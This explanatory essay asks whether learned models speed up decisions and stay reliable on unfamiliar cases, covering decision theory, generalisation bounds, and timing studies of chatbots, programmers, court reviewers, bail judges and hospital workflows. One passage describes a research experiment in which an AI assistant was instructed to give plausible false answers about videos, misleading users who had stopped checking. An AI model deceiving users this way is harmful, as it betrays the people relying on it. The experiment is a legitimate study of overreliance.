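# Whether machine learning speeds up human decisions and can be relied on in unfamiliar cases

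## Decisions, learned models and the training distribution

Machine learning is the branch of computing in which people make a program by fitting it to examples, rather than by writing out every rule as in older methods. The resulting programs, called learned models, range from a credit-scoring formula with a dozen adjustable numbers to a large language model with billions, which its makers first fitted to predict the next word in an enormous body of text. Banks, hospitals and public offices use learned models to advise staff, sort incoming cases, draft answers and sometimes make decisions outright.

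Speed is a large part of machine learning's appeal. In *FCA Seeks More AI Regulation as Agents Take Over Finance* (2026), PYMNTS reported that Maik Taro Wehmeyer, chief executive of the software vendor Taktile, described a small-business owner hearing back about a loan within five minutes instead of 14 days. This is a vendor's hope, unsupported by measurement. A well-known objection, made in the *Communications of the ACM* column *Does AI Prediction Scale to Decision Making?*, is that learned models work from past data, so they suit recurring, well-defined problems and fail on new ones, where people have to reason and experiment. These claims raise the questions of whether, and by how much, learned models speed up decisions, and whether anyone can rely on them in cases unlike their training examples.

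A hypothetical lender illustrates both questions. Its loan desk receives 100 applications a week from small businesses. Most come from the kinds of firms it has served for years, such as a bakery that wants a second oven or a plumber who wants a van. A few are unlike any in its files. For example, one start-up wants to farm kelp and repay its loan by selling carbon credits, and no earlier borrower earned its income from either.

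### The parts of a decision

The loan officer handling the bakery's application has to gather information (accounts, tax returns, perhaps a phone call), predict what would happen if she made the loan, and weigh the possible outcomes. She also needs the authority to choose. Then somebody has to act on her choice and release the money.

Engineers have long divided the work in a similar way. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, distinguished acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying it out, and pointed out that a designer can automate each of these to a different degree, from fully manual to fully automatic. Their scheme puts both weighing and authority under "selection". For a loan desk it is useful to separate them, because a program may work out which option scores best while a person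 is still responsible for the decision.

The parts need not come in a fixed order. *From Data to Knowledge to Action* (2020) includes among the decisions whether to collect more information before acting, given what it costs and how long it takes to arrive. The officer faces this decision whenever she considers asking the kelp farmers for another document.

People usually treat predicting outcomes and weighing them as one step. *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2019) separates the two using standard decision theory. The best action *x* has the highest expected payoff, Σ P(*θ* | *s*) · *u(x, θ)*, where *θ* is the uncertain state of the world, *s* is the evidence, *u(x, θ)* is the payoff of the action in that state, and the sum runs over the possible states. Prediction supplies the probabilities P. Judgment is the paper's term for the work of finding out the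 payoffs *u*.

Suppose the lender earns £1,000 if a borrower repays a loan and loses £6,000 if the borrower defaults. A learned model predicts a 10% chance that the bakery will default. Lending then has an expected payoff of 0.9 × £1,000 − 0.1 × £6,000 = £300, so the officer should lend. If a default cost £10,000 instead, the same 10% prediction would give an expected loss of £100, and she should refuse.

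In their 2019 model, Agrawal and colleagues assume without testing that only people can exercise judgment. That assumption is less plausible now. A language model will propose payoffs when asked, and a lender could estimate them by fitting a program to its officers' past choices. The lender would still have to adopt those payoffs as its own.

*Redeeming Data Science by Decision Modelling* (2023) warns against treating a model's prediction as a recommendation, and against confusing the inputs a decision-maker controls with those that only describe the situation. The loan desk could easily make these mistakes. If its officers used to give shaky firms only small loans, the files will show more defaults among small loans, and a careless reader of the model would conclude that lending more makes borrowers safer.

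### Four ways a model enters

For advice, the model supplies a probability or a suggestion, which replaces some or all of the officer's prediction, and the officer does the rest. For sorting, the model routes each case, sending plain applications to a fast queue and doubtful ones to a senior colleague. This doesn't approve or reject anyone, but the order of the queue determines who waits. For drafting, a language model reads the file and writes the credit memo or the letter, and the officer edits and signs it. A draft usually combines a prediction, a weighing and a proposed choice, so it is quick to use but harder to check part by part. Full automation also takes over the remaining parts of the decision, so the model's output and a rule such as "approve below 14%" trigger the payment without anyone looking at the case.

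In October 2026 the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority published a survey in which 105 firms in British finance answered detailed questions about AI agents. These are learned models with software that lets them carry out tasks in steps. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 80% of these firms used agents for decision support, 46% had agents that act within preset rules, and 22% had agents that need a person's approval for certain actions. Only 2% had agents with broad autonomy. No more than 9% expected to let agents approve outcomes for customers, execute trades or start payments within the coming year.

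Those figures concern agents, but older kinds of model were used in decisions well before them. In the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), firms reported some degree of automated decision-making in 55% of their uses of AI and full autonomy in 2%. The most common type of model at the time was gradient boosting, which adds up many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones. The 2024 percentages are shares of uses, while the 2026 ones are shares of firms, so comparing them doesn't show a trend.

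A firm's description of its system is weak evidence of who makes the decisions. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, sells lenders a score for each consumer's likelihood of repaying. It maintained that it only supplied information and that the lenders made the decisions. The Court of Justice of the European Union disagreed in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). The German court that referred the case had found that banks refuse the loan in almost all cases where the score is too low. The EU court held that where a lender "draws strongly" on a score, producing the score is itself an automated decision under data-protection law. The same practical test applies outside the law: if people almost never depart from a system's output, the decision is automated, even if the organisation chart assigns it to a person. In its October 2026 guidance, as summarised in the National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services*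 (2026), Britain's Financial Conduct Authority similarly asks for human oversight that is more than box-ticking, and it leaves firms responsible for what happens to their customers.

### Fitting a model to examples

Suppose the lender has 10,000 finished loans on file and knows which borrowers repaid. Its analysts choose a form of rule with adjustable numbers, such as a weighted sum of income, debts and years in business. A computer applies the rule to the examples, measures the error in the predictions, adjusts the numbers to reduce the error slightly, and repeats this until the error stops shrinking. Fitting a language model involves the same loop on a much larger scale.

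A model's good score on the examples used to fit it is weak evidence that it will do well on new ones. Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, compares fitting to choosing an archer for a competition after letting each candidate shoot once. If there are enough poor archers, one of them will probably hit the bull's-eye by luck and be chosen. Fitting likewise picks one rule from a great many, and that rule may have scored well because it happened to suit those particular examples.

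Analysts therefore hold back some of the examples as a test set and score the finished model on them. They must not use the test set in any earlier choice, and it has to be large enough. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) describes a test set of 18 cases, of which about three should be positive, meaning that they show the outcome the model is meant to catch. An unlucky split may contain only one positive case. A model can then get 17 of 18 right, or 94.4%, without anyone learning whether it catches positives. In lending, where a positive case is a default, a rule that predicts repayment for everybody would get the same score.

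Cashman (2025), in *PAC Learning*, uses a game from a 1989 paper by Anselm Blumer and colleagues to explain why accuracy on a test set should carry over to next month's applicants. Somebody hides a rectangle on a plane. Points appear at random, each labelled as inside or outside, and the player has to guess the rectangle. For the loan desk, let one axis be income and the other debt, and let the rectangle contain the firms that repay. A simple strategy is to draw the tightest rectangle around all the inside points so far. This guess always lies within the hidden rectangle, so it can be wrong only in the margin between the two, which consists of four strips along the edges.

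A strip stays wide only if no example has landed in it. Take a strip wide enough to catch a share *ε*/4 of all points. The chance that *M* independent examples all miss it is (1 − *ε*/4)^*M*, and the chance that this happens with at least one of the four strips is at most four times as large. It follows that with

*M* ≥ (4/*ε*) · ln(4/*δ*)

examples, the guess will be wrong on at most a share *ε* of new points, with a probability of at least 1 − *δ*. For an error of 5% and a confidence of 90%, that comes to 296 examples.

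New points will seldom fall in a strip that 296 examples have missed, provided the same process produces both the examples and the new points. The training distribution is the mix of cases from which the examples came, with their frequencies, and the guarantee covers only new cases from that distribution. If applicants start to arrive from somewhere else, many of them may fall in the strip that the examples missed. Cashman gives the example of a self-driving car whose makers trained its vision in the rainy Pacific Northwest and then sent it into a desert. *Lecture notes* (2026) uses a data set for telling cats from dogs that also contains pictures of toads.

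A distribution shift is any difference between the cases used to train a model and the cases it is applied to. An out-of-distribution case is one that would never or almost never occur in the training distribution, such as the kelp farm. Good results on the test set don't show that the model can handle such cases, because the analysts took the test set from the same files as the training data. The lender's files also show repayment only for firms that got a loan, so the training distribution covers only approved applicants, while its staff assess everyone who applies.

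An outsider often cannot tell which cases are unfamiliar to a language model. *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, points out that developers train these models on huge, barely curated collections of web text, and that the people who test them do not know what those collections contained. It also reports that accuracy figures do not carry over even between similar data sets, although the ranking of models on one data set often held on others when image recognition led the field. A lender might therefore learn from a published test which of two models is better, but not how often either will be wrong with the lender's own applicants.

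A learned model may still give the right answer for the kelp farm, perhaps because what matters about kelp farms also matters about bakeries. But its measured accuracy is not evidence that it will, so other evidence is needed to find out.

### What counts as saving time

"Faster" can refer to several quantities. Decision time is how long one person spends on one decision, including reading and checking a model's output. Cycle time is the time from when a case reaches the organisation until its decision takes effect, including any waiting. Throughput is the number of decisions the organisation completes in a given period. If the officer spends 40 minutes on an application that takes ten days to pass through the bank, halving her decision time may get the applicant the money 20 minutes sooner. Hiring a second officer could double the desk's throughput without changing decision time.

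A faster decision is a gain only if it is about as good as the slower one. The comparison should therefore measure both the time a loan officer takes and the number of bad loans she approves, with and without the model. If her time costs £40 an hour and the model saves her half an hour per application, the lender saves £20 on each one. If the lender loses £6,000 on each default, one additional bad loan in every 300 applications cancels that saving.

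The time a model saves depends on how often the officer can rely on its answer. She needs *T* minutes to decide an application on her own and *r* minutes to read and check the model's answer. She can rely on that answer for a share *q* of applications and has to work out the others from the start. Her average decision time is therefore *r* + (1 − *q*)*T*, so the model saves her *qT* − *r* minutes per application. With *T* = 40 and *r* = 5, she saves 31 minutes if she can rely on the answer nine times in ten and 15 minutes if she can do so half the time. If she can rely on it only one time in ten, the model adds a minute to her average.

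The officer could always raise *q* by checking less. This would save time, but some of the saving would come from overreliance, which means accepting a model's output when it is wrong. *q* should count only the applications on which the model's answer should be accepted. That share depends on how well the model handles unfamiliar businesses, such as the kelp farm, and on whether the officer can tell them from familiar ones, such as a bakery, without first spending the 40 minutes on checking.

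## How long a person takes to decide with a model's help

The five minutes that the loan officer spends on each of the model's answers consist of asking the model, waiting for its output, and reading and checking it. If these take *a*, *w* and *c* minutes, then *r* = *a* + *w* + *c*, and the model saves her time only when

*a* + *w* + *c* < *qT*.

*T* is the time she needs on her own, and *q* is the share of cases in which she can rely on the model's answer. If *T* is 40 minutes, spending the five minutes saves her time on average once *q* exceeds 12.5%.

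A model can save much less time on short decisions. Suppose the officer needs 60 seconds to decide on her own whether a late borrower should get a letter or a phone call. With a model, she types a question for 25 seconds, waits 3 seconds and spends 30 seconds on the answer, for a total of 58 seconds. She saves two seconds per decision if every answer is reliable. If one answer in ten is unreliable and she then has to decide on her own, she loses an average of four seconds per decision.

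The design of the software affects how long asking, waiting and checking take. Asking takes no time if a program runs the model on every file as it arrives, as lenders do with credit scores. Waiting takes seconds for a short chat reply and much longer for an agent that works through many steps, although the officer can do something else in the meantime. Checking is quick if the output points to the evidence, but otherwise it can take as long as the original task.

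### Small tasks with a chatbot

Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report the most detailed timing of these parts in *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction*. They recruited 1,237 American adults online. Of these, 401 predicted how long tasks would take, alone or with help, and 836 did the tasks, alone or with a chat window running GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. The 24 tasks could each be finished within five minutes, and included naming Olympic medallists, explaining how to boil an egg and summarising an article. A hidden timer recorded how long each one took.

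People expected the chatbot to save them 68.5 seconds per task, but the times of the groups with and without it did not differ significantly overall. Predictions for unaided work were accurate on average, while people with the chatbot took almost a minute longer than predicted. Yu and colleagues call this the speedup illusion. It was much weaker for human help, and people expected a highly intelligent fellow participant to save them only 17 seconds.

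The chatbot saved about 26 seconds on the difficult tasks but made no detectable difference on the easy ones. Only three of the 24 individual tasks were significantly faster with the chatbot: finding ten other words for "enjoy", summarising a long article and editing a long text. The last two involve a lot of reading or writing, so *T* is large compared with the time it takes to ask.

People spent only 2.89 seconds on average waiting for the response. They split the rest of the time roughly equally overall between writing the prompt and dealing with the response, though the split varied widely between tasks. When people had to process or combine information, writing the prompt took 33 seconds longer than dealing with the response. On a logic problem, dealing with the response took 114 seconds longer than writing the prompt, because GPT-4o tended to give long answers full of symbols that people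 struggled to follow. People took about 111 seconds longer on that problem with the chatbot than without it, although the forecasters had expected it to save them over two minutes.

People rated their work 0.61 points less demanding on a seven-point scale with the chatbot, and the reduction was significant for 15 of the 24 tasks. Yu and colleagues suggest that people mistake saved effort for saved time, which is plausible, but the experiment didn't test this directly. It does show that a user's feeling that the work was easier is poor evidence that it went faster.

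The result is limited because the participants were paid online workers with little at stake, and a newer model might write clearer answers than GPT-4o did. The researchers also left out wrong and careless answers, so the times do not include time spent discovering a mistake and starting again. Outside an experiment, people can skip the chatbot when they would be faster alone, but the forecasts suggest that they often don't know when that is.

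### Programmers' estimates and their measured times

Similar gaps between expectation and measurement appear in much longer work. A programming task involves many decisions, so its length is not strictly a decision time, but programmers are among the heaviest users of language models and researchers have timed them carefully. In early 2025 the research organisation METR ran a trial in which experienced open-source developers listed tasks they planned to do, and METR randomly chose whether they could use AI on each one. Developers took 19% longer when they were allowed to use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%.

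METR (2026) reported a second experiment, which began in August 2025 with newer tools and covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial were 18% faster with AI, with an interval from 38% faster to 9% slower. The 47 new recruits were 4% faster, with an interval from 15% faster to 9% slower. Both intervals include zero, so the data are compatible with no effect or with a substantial gain.

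METR considers these figures unreliable and thinks they probably understate the gain. Many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, and some of them declined to take part. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI, presumably the tasks where it helps most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have discouraged others. The time spent on each task also became harder to measure, because developers can work on something else while an agent is busy. The tools in the experiment are now about a year old, so the experiment is weak evidence of how much programmers gain today.

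Self-reported speedups are far larger. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, and the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. When asked about the value of their work instead, respondents gave median answers ranging from 1.4 to 2 times. METR had expected this gap because people use AI for extra jobs that it makes quick, such as building an interactive dashboard for their data, which would take a long time by hand but are not worth much.

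The survey and the experiments cover different people, months and questions, so the difference between their figures doesn't measure how much respondents exaggerated. The 2025 trial is more informative because it collected estimates and measurements from the same developers, who overestimated AI's effect on their time by 40 percentage points on average. METR's staff, who know that result well, reported the smallest gains in value of any group in the survey. They may be better calibrated or just more cautious.

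Another way to estimate time savings, also without timing anyone, is to have a language model read chat transcripts and guess how long each task would have taken with and without help. One such estimate put the reduction in time per task at 80% when people used Anthropic's Claude. METR (2026) argues that the output gain economists would calculate from this figure is probably too high, because the figure covers only the queries people brought to Claude, and other tasks in the same line of work may benefit much less.

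### Reviewing court files

Decisions made with a model's help can be both faster and better. Staff at the Superior Court of Los Angeles County review up to 30,000 requests a year for default judgments in debt cases. A creditor can win such a judgment when the debtor never responds, so nobody on the other side points out errors. Each case has about 55 pages of documents, and the court's attorneys have an average of four minutes to check more than a dozen legal requirements.

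Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, built an assistant for this work using GPT-4.1, another OpenAI model. For each requirement, the assistant retrieves the relevant pages and extracts quotes and tables. A program then confirms that these appear in the original documents. The model recommends "satisfied" or "not satisfied" only after this check, with citations that let the reader open the cited page.

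The researchers gave 66 law students 80 minutes of training and had each of them review 12 cases, with or without the assistant. Students who had the assistant took an average of 12.8 seconds less per requirement, down 25.9% from about 49 seconds. Their accuracy was also 5.3 percentage points higher.

This differs from the chatbot experiment partly because the students didn't have to ask for anything. The recommendations were on the screen next to the case, so *a* and *w* were close to zero. *T* was also mostly spent searching. To check the date of a borrower's last payment, an unaided student has to search through the exhibits, while an assisted student can open the cited page. Review time fell by 34% on that requirement, and errors fell by 47%. Time savings were smaller, and not statistically significant, where the evidence is in one predictable place (7%) or where the reviewer has to reason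 about a chain of sales of the debt (18%).

The task was also narrow. Every case raised the same seven questions, and the developers tuned the assistant on 20 cases from the same sample as the 168 test cases. Its good results therefore apply to ordinary filings at one court and are weak evidence of how it would handle an unusual filing.

It is harder to tell how much the citations contributed, because no group of students saw recommendations without them. An earlier experiment that Worledge and colleagues describe provides some indirect evidence. Nielsen and colleagues gave 206 law students either AI summaries of legal complaints or the complaints themselves with important passages highlighted. Highlighting cut the time by 30% without a measured loss of quality, while summaries alone saved no time. Readers can check a highlighted passage in place but have to go back to the document to verify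 a summary.

The court may not see the same gains. Its staff have much more practice and work faster than the students, who had up to ten minutes per case. Students who used the assistant also accepted some of its wrong recommendations on requirements that unaided students had judged correctly, though they caught most of its mistakes.

### Saving time by checking less

If an experimenter records only time, the time people save by checking less looks like a benefit of the model. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues, 2024) measured accuracy and overreliance as well as time. Participants played doctors who had to choose medicines for sick aliens by applying a page of logical rules. A simulated assistant recommended the best medicine for 60% of the aliens, a second-best one for 20% and a wrong one for 20%.

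In the larger of the study's two experiments, with 316 people, some worked at their own pace and others saw a timer with a recommended time of 60 seconds per alien. Some got the assistant's advice along with the puzzle, while others got it only after answering and could then change their answer. In the table, accuracy is the average score, with half a point for a second-best medicine. Overreliance is how often people gave the same answer as the assistant when its advice was wrong or second-best.

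| Swaroop and colleagues, second experiment | Seconds | Accuracy | Overreliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No timer, no advice | 86 | 0.66 | – |
| No timer, advice first | 76 | 0.77 | 0.41 |
| No timer, advice after own answer | 79 | 0.79 | 0.36 |
| Timer, no advice | 44 | 0.51 | – |
| Timer, advice first | 41 | 0.74 | 0.59 |
| Timer, advice after own answer | 55 | 0.76 | 0.44 |

Advice that comes after a person has already decided alone can hardly save time, because the person then has to read the advice as well. Under time pressure, people who saw the assistant's advice second took 55 seconds, compared with 44 for people who had no advice. People who saw the advice first were 14 seconds faster than those who saw it second, but they accepted faulty advice more often.

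The overreliance lowered the average score only slightly. Overreliance rose by 15 percentage points, but only on the 40% of puzzles with faulty advice, so the increase affected about six puzzles in every hundred, and half of the faulty recommendations still earned half a point. It would have done more harm with a worse assistant or more serious mistakes. When a deadline already fixes how long people take, good advice mainly improves their decisions. Under the timer, seeing the advice first raised accuracy to 0.74, from 0.51 with no advice, and saved only three seconds.

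People who overrelied most in the first ten minutes also tended to do so in the next ten. In an exploratory analysis of hard puzzles under time pressure, the half of participants who overrelied more scored 70% when the advice came second and 55% when it came first. The other half did about as well either way and were faster when the advice came first. A lender that could identify the officers who overrely on advice could therefore slow down only those officers.

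*Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (Møller, Bassignana and colleagues, 2026) used real news and history videos and a working language model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, whereas the previous study used fictional aliens and an assistant with a fixed error rate. In three rounds, 917 people answered questions about the videos. A control group had only the videos. A second group could also ask an assistant that had access to the videos. A third group had the same assistant, but in the final round the researchers instructed it to give plausible false answers.

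The helpful assistant saved more time as people got used to it. For videos of one to five minutes, the time saved compared with the control group grew from 16.5% in the first round to 37.1% in the third. For videos under a minute, it grew from 7.8% to 15.1%. Between the first and last rounds, the share of longer-video questions that people answered by asking the assistant, without watching the relevant passage to check, rose by 17 percentage points. This shortcut was fairly sensible while the assistant was truthful, since people who skipped the passage were only 5 to 8 points less accurate than people who watched it.

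Once the assistant began to deceive, people who had skipped the passage got only about 20% of the answers right, while those who had watched it stayed within ten points of the control group. Average confidence remained around 4.5 out of 5 in all groups. With the longer videos, people with the deceiving assistant still finished 24.1% faster than the control group, so completion times alone would have made the assistant look helpful. With the short videos they were 1.5% slower, perhaps because some had become suspicious. The share of short-video answers for which people consulted the assistant and then the video roughly doubled, to 15.7%.

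This is a harsh test because the assistant gave false answers more than 90% of the time after people had come to trust it over two rounds, which few real products would do. But a model can become less accurate without warning when the cases change, and people who have stopped checking its answers would be slow to notice.

Many trials are poorly suited to detecting such habits. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic advice, 149 of them in medicine. Only 51 dealt with the possibility that users change their behaviour as they use the tool. Wang and Baiocchi propose measuring separately how advice affects a person the first time they see it, how that effect changes with repeated use, and how well the person decides if the advice is then withdrawn. A doctor might spend a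 few minutes on careful comparison at first, then become more likely to click "accept" with repeated use. An average over the whole trial would mix these two effects.

### Advice that makes people think for longer

So far *T* has been fixed, but advice can change how much work a person decides to do. Boyacı, Canyakmaz and de Véricourt modelled this mathematically for a person with limited attention, who examines a case only as far as the likely improvement in the decision justifies the effort. A machine gives this person accurate but incomplete information that takes no effort to absorb. In the model, this information always improves accuracy overall, but it can also lead the person to put in more effort than they would without it.

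For example, if a lender gains £1,000 when a loan is repaid and loses £6,000 when the borrower defaults, the loan officer should lend only if the chance of default is below one in seven. Suppose a new restaurant applies and she thinks that 40% of new restaurants default. Her odds of default are 2 to 3, and they would have to fall to 1 to 6 before she would lend. She would need to find evidence in the file that is four times as likely to come from a firm that repays as from one that defaults. If she thinks she is unlikely to find it, she will refuse after two minutes without reading the rest.

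Now suppose a model analyses the restaurant's accounts and the result lowers her estimate to 15%. Her estimate is now just above the threshold, so almost any favourable detail would change her decision, and it makes sense to spend the full 40 minutes on the file. The decision takes 20 times as long as it would have without the model, but the lender may gain a good customer it would otherwise have turned away. Advice can also shorten a decision, by moving her estimate from near the threshold to far from it.

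According to the theory, people are most likely to put in extra effort when they are under time pressure or juggling several tasks, because they would otherwise decide with hardly a look. In the alien experiment, decisions did not take longer when the advice came first. But that experiment wasn't a fair test of the theory, because its assistant was often wrong and recommended a complete answer, while the theory concerns accurate information about part of a case. The theory also assumes that people divide their attention optimally, and there is some reason to doubt this, since people confidently trusted the deceiving assistant. Still, the theory shows that a longer decision time is not in itself a sign that advice has failed.

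### Risk scores for bail judges

Advice may also leave decisions about as good as they were. In Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge sees people soon after their arrest and decides whether to release them on a signature alone or require a cash deposit. The Public Safety Assessment is a scoring formula that uses age and criminal history to rate the risk that someone will miss a court date, commit a new crime or commit a violent one, and a further set of rules turns the scores into a recommendation. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) analysed 1,891 cases from a trial that randomised whether the judge saw the scores and the recommendation.

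Judging the judge's accuracy is difficult because of a gap in the records like the one in the lender's files. If the judge requires cash, nobody finds out how the person would have behaved after release on a signature. Randomisation gets around this. Let *B* be the share of people who would behave well if released on a signature. The judge makes an error either by releasing someone who then misbehaves, which the records show, or by requiring cash from someone who would have behaved well, which they don't. The share of unnecessary cash demands equals *B* minus the share of people whom the judge released and who behaved well. Nobody knows *B*, but it should be the same with and without the scores, apart from chance, because the cases were divided at random. It therefore cancels out when the researchers subtract one error rate from the other:

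change in errors = change in (released and misbehaved) − change in (released and behaved well).

This requires the scores to affect a person's behaviour only through the judge's decision. That would not hold if, for example, the judge told people their scores and this influenced what they did next.

The judge agreed with the recommendation in about 70% of cases without seeing it and in 75.5% after seeing it. Seeing it changed some decisions but did not significantly reduce the error rate for any of the three kinds of misconduct. Following the recommendation automatically would probably have led to worse decisions, because the recommendation was cash bail for too many people who would have behaved well. A language model tested in place of the judge also made worse decisions than the judge did.

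The data are interim and come from one county, and the researchers present the analysis mainly to illustrate their method. In the trial, the same judge received scores in some cases but not others, so experience with the scores could have influenced the decisions made without them. An earlier analysis found no such influence, although Wang and Baiocchi note that the test may have been too weak to detect it.

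Other evidence from American courts is consistent with this. In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) reviewed studies of risk scores in bail, sentencing and parole, and concluded that the scores have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions. Judges often override them. The scores are only moderately good at ranking people by risk. On a common measure, where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means a perfect ranking, six tools for pretrial decisions scored between 0.64 and 0.73. A judge can notice things the formula leaves out, such as remorse, but may also be swayed by fatigue or a defendant's manner. Researchers still know little about whether a given override corrects the formula or adds an error.

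The Wisconsin analysis examines the quality of decisions but doesn't report how long they took. A judge who holds the same hearing and also reads the scores will spend an extra *c* on each case, the time it takes to read them. The scores could save time only if they let the judge skip part of the work, such as reading the full criminal record. The finding that accuracy did not fall would need to be tested again under this shorter routine.

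## How long an organisation takes to decide

A loan officer who works twice as fast may hardly shorten an applicant's wait. At the hypothetical lender, an application takes ten days from arrival to payment. Assessment takes two of those days, including the time the application waits for the officer. During the other eight, the applicant looks for a missing tax return, a surveyor values the premises, a credit committee approves the loan at its weekly meeting and the payments team releases the money. The officer's model doesn't speed up any of these steps. The steps also depend on each other, since the committee won't look at a file without the valuation.

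Gene Amdahl, a computer designer, made the general argument in 1967 about machines with several processors. Let *p* be the share of the total time that a process spends on one step. If that step becomes *s* times faster and everything else stays the same, the whole process becomes faster by a factor of

*S* = 1/((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

This is Amdahl's law. For the lender, *p* is 0.2. If a model makes assessment ten times faster, cutting it from two days to 0.2, the whole cycle takes 8.2 days and *S* is 1.22. Even an instant assessment would leave eight days, a speed-up of 1.25. The lender might do better by having the committee meet more often. With weekly meetings, a file waits three and a half days on average, ignoring weekends. Daily meetings would cut that to half a day, saving three days, while a faster assessment could save at most two.

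The step that speeds up includes waiting as well as work, and waiting time can fall by a much larger proportion than working time. Suppose 100 applications a week reach the desk at irregular intervals and the desk can handle 104. In the simplest textbook model of a queue, an application then spends an average of 1/(104 − 100) of a week there, or 1.75 days. If a learned model lets the desk handle 114 a week, the average falls to 1/14 of a week, or half a day. Because the desk was close to its limit, working about 10% faster makes the step three and a half times as fast, but the application still spends eight days elsewhere.

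A lender's waiting times can also grow if models increase the number of cases. Suppose language models make applications so easy to write that a desk able to handle 114 a week receives 150. The backlog then grows by 36 a week, and after ten weeks a new application has to wait more than three weeks, even though staff are working as fast as before. A similar backlog forms when officers finish twice as many assessments and send them all to the same committee. The lender can let people wait, hire more reviewers, look at each case less closely or make it harder to apply.

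### Faster X-ray reports

The clearest measurement of one fast step inside a slow process comes from a randomised trial at five British hospital trusts, reported in *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, 2026). Someone with suspected lung cancer usually has a chest X-ray, then a CT scan if the X-ray looks suspicious, and then an appointment with specialists. In the trial, a machine learning model analysed X-rays ordered by family doctors. On randomly chosen days, the software also moved the X-rays it classified as abnormal up the queue for reporting.

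The analysis covered 93,326 X-rays. The median time to a report was 34 hours on days with sorting and 47 hours on days without. The median time to a CT scan was 53 days either way. Among the 558 people who turned out to have lung cancer, the median time to diagnosis was 44 days with sorting and 46 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Amdahl's law predicts roughly this result. Thirteen hours is about 1% of 46 days. That is far too small a difference for the trial to detect, because its confidence interval for the time to diagnosis ran from 17% shorter to 16% longer. The hope was that a quicker report would lead to a quicker scan. National guidance recommends a CT scan on the same day, but hospitals did this only 88 times on days with sorting and 84 times on days without. Nick Woznitza, who led the trial, told UCLH (2026), the London hospital trust where he works, that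 the bottleneck is "everything that happens next", such as telling the patient and finding a slot for the scan.

Sorting can speed up the whole process if people are ready to act on the results. *Artificial Intelligence Across the Radiology Workflow* describes software that detects blocked large arteries in the brain. With the software, hospitals notified the stroke team 22 minutes sooner after the scan and began the procedure to remove the blockage 23 minutes sooner after the patient's arrival. Treatment began earlier by about as much as notification did, probably because a stroke team is on call and drops other work when an alert arrives. The comparison found an association in one group of patients, so other changes at the hospitals may have contributed.

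### Code that waits for a reviewer

Software companies keep unusually good records of approvals. A developer submits a finished change as a pull request, and traditionally a colleague reads it before it becomes part of the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a company whose technology chief announced in June 2025 that AI should double the number of accepted pull requests per engineer within a year. The company reached the target in the tenth month.

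| He and colleagues | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Share on which a reviewing person wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Share reviewed by an AI program | 19% | 84% |

It is uncertain how much of the doubling AI caused, because developers chose when to start using it. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after starting with that of coworkers whose use did not change in the same months. Their main estimate is a 46% gain at the level of use reached by April 2026, most of which built up over months of use. Two stricter methods gave smaller average effects that were not clearly distinguishable from zero. The company placed no limit on spending on AI tools, so other firms would probably see smaller gains.

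The company's pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. He and colleagues measured how long accepted pull requests took, counting from the developer's first saved change. At the peak in 2025, the slowest tenth took at least about 66 hours, and this threshold then came down again. For pull requests that received a written comment from a person, the threshold rose from 63 hours to 114 and was still about 73 in 2026. The company recovered its overall speed by sending fewer changes through this kind of review, which never returned to its earlier pace.

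Pull requests labelled as AI-written took 22% longer from start to finish than unlabelled ones of similar size by the same author in the same month, even though the programming took slightly less time. Most of the delay came after a person had begun reviewing them. They didn't go through more rounds of revision, which suggests that the extra time wasn't spent fixing worse code, although the code may have been harder to understand.

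*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that in public software projects for AI research, people reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no trace of AI, and that this share held steady as AI use spread. The rate for AI-written pull requests was typically 8 percentage points lower, but weighting the results by contributor removed the gap, so a few prolific accounts probably explain it. Among the contributors with the strongest signs of automation ("fleet operators"), the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

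### From code to finished products

More approved changes may not lead to more finished products. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week one year earlier, to reduce the number of people in the comparison group who were privately using AI. Among developers who had adopted every kind of tool, including agents that work unattended, commits (saved bundles of changes) rose by 180%, the number of projects they worked on rose by 50%, and releases (packaged versions meant for users) rose by only 30%.

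Demirer and colleagues explain this with a production function in which people have to do further work on whatever the previous stage delivers. In its simplest form,

*Y* = (*a* · *X*^*ρ* + (1 − *a*) · *H*^*ρ*)^(1/*ρ*),

where *Y* is the output of a stage, *X* is the material coming in, *H* is the human effort applied to it and *a* is the weight on the incoming material. The number *ρ* determines how well more of one input makes up for a shortage of the other. Economists usually express this as the elasticity of substitution, *σ* = 1/(1 − *ρ*), where a value near zero means that extra material is almost useless without extra effort. Demirer and colleagues estimate *σ* at 0.25, so *ρ* is −3.

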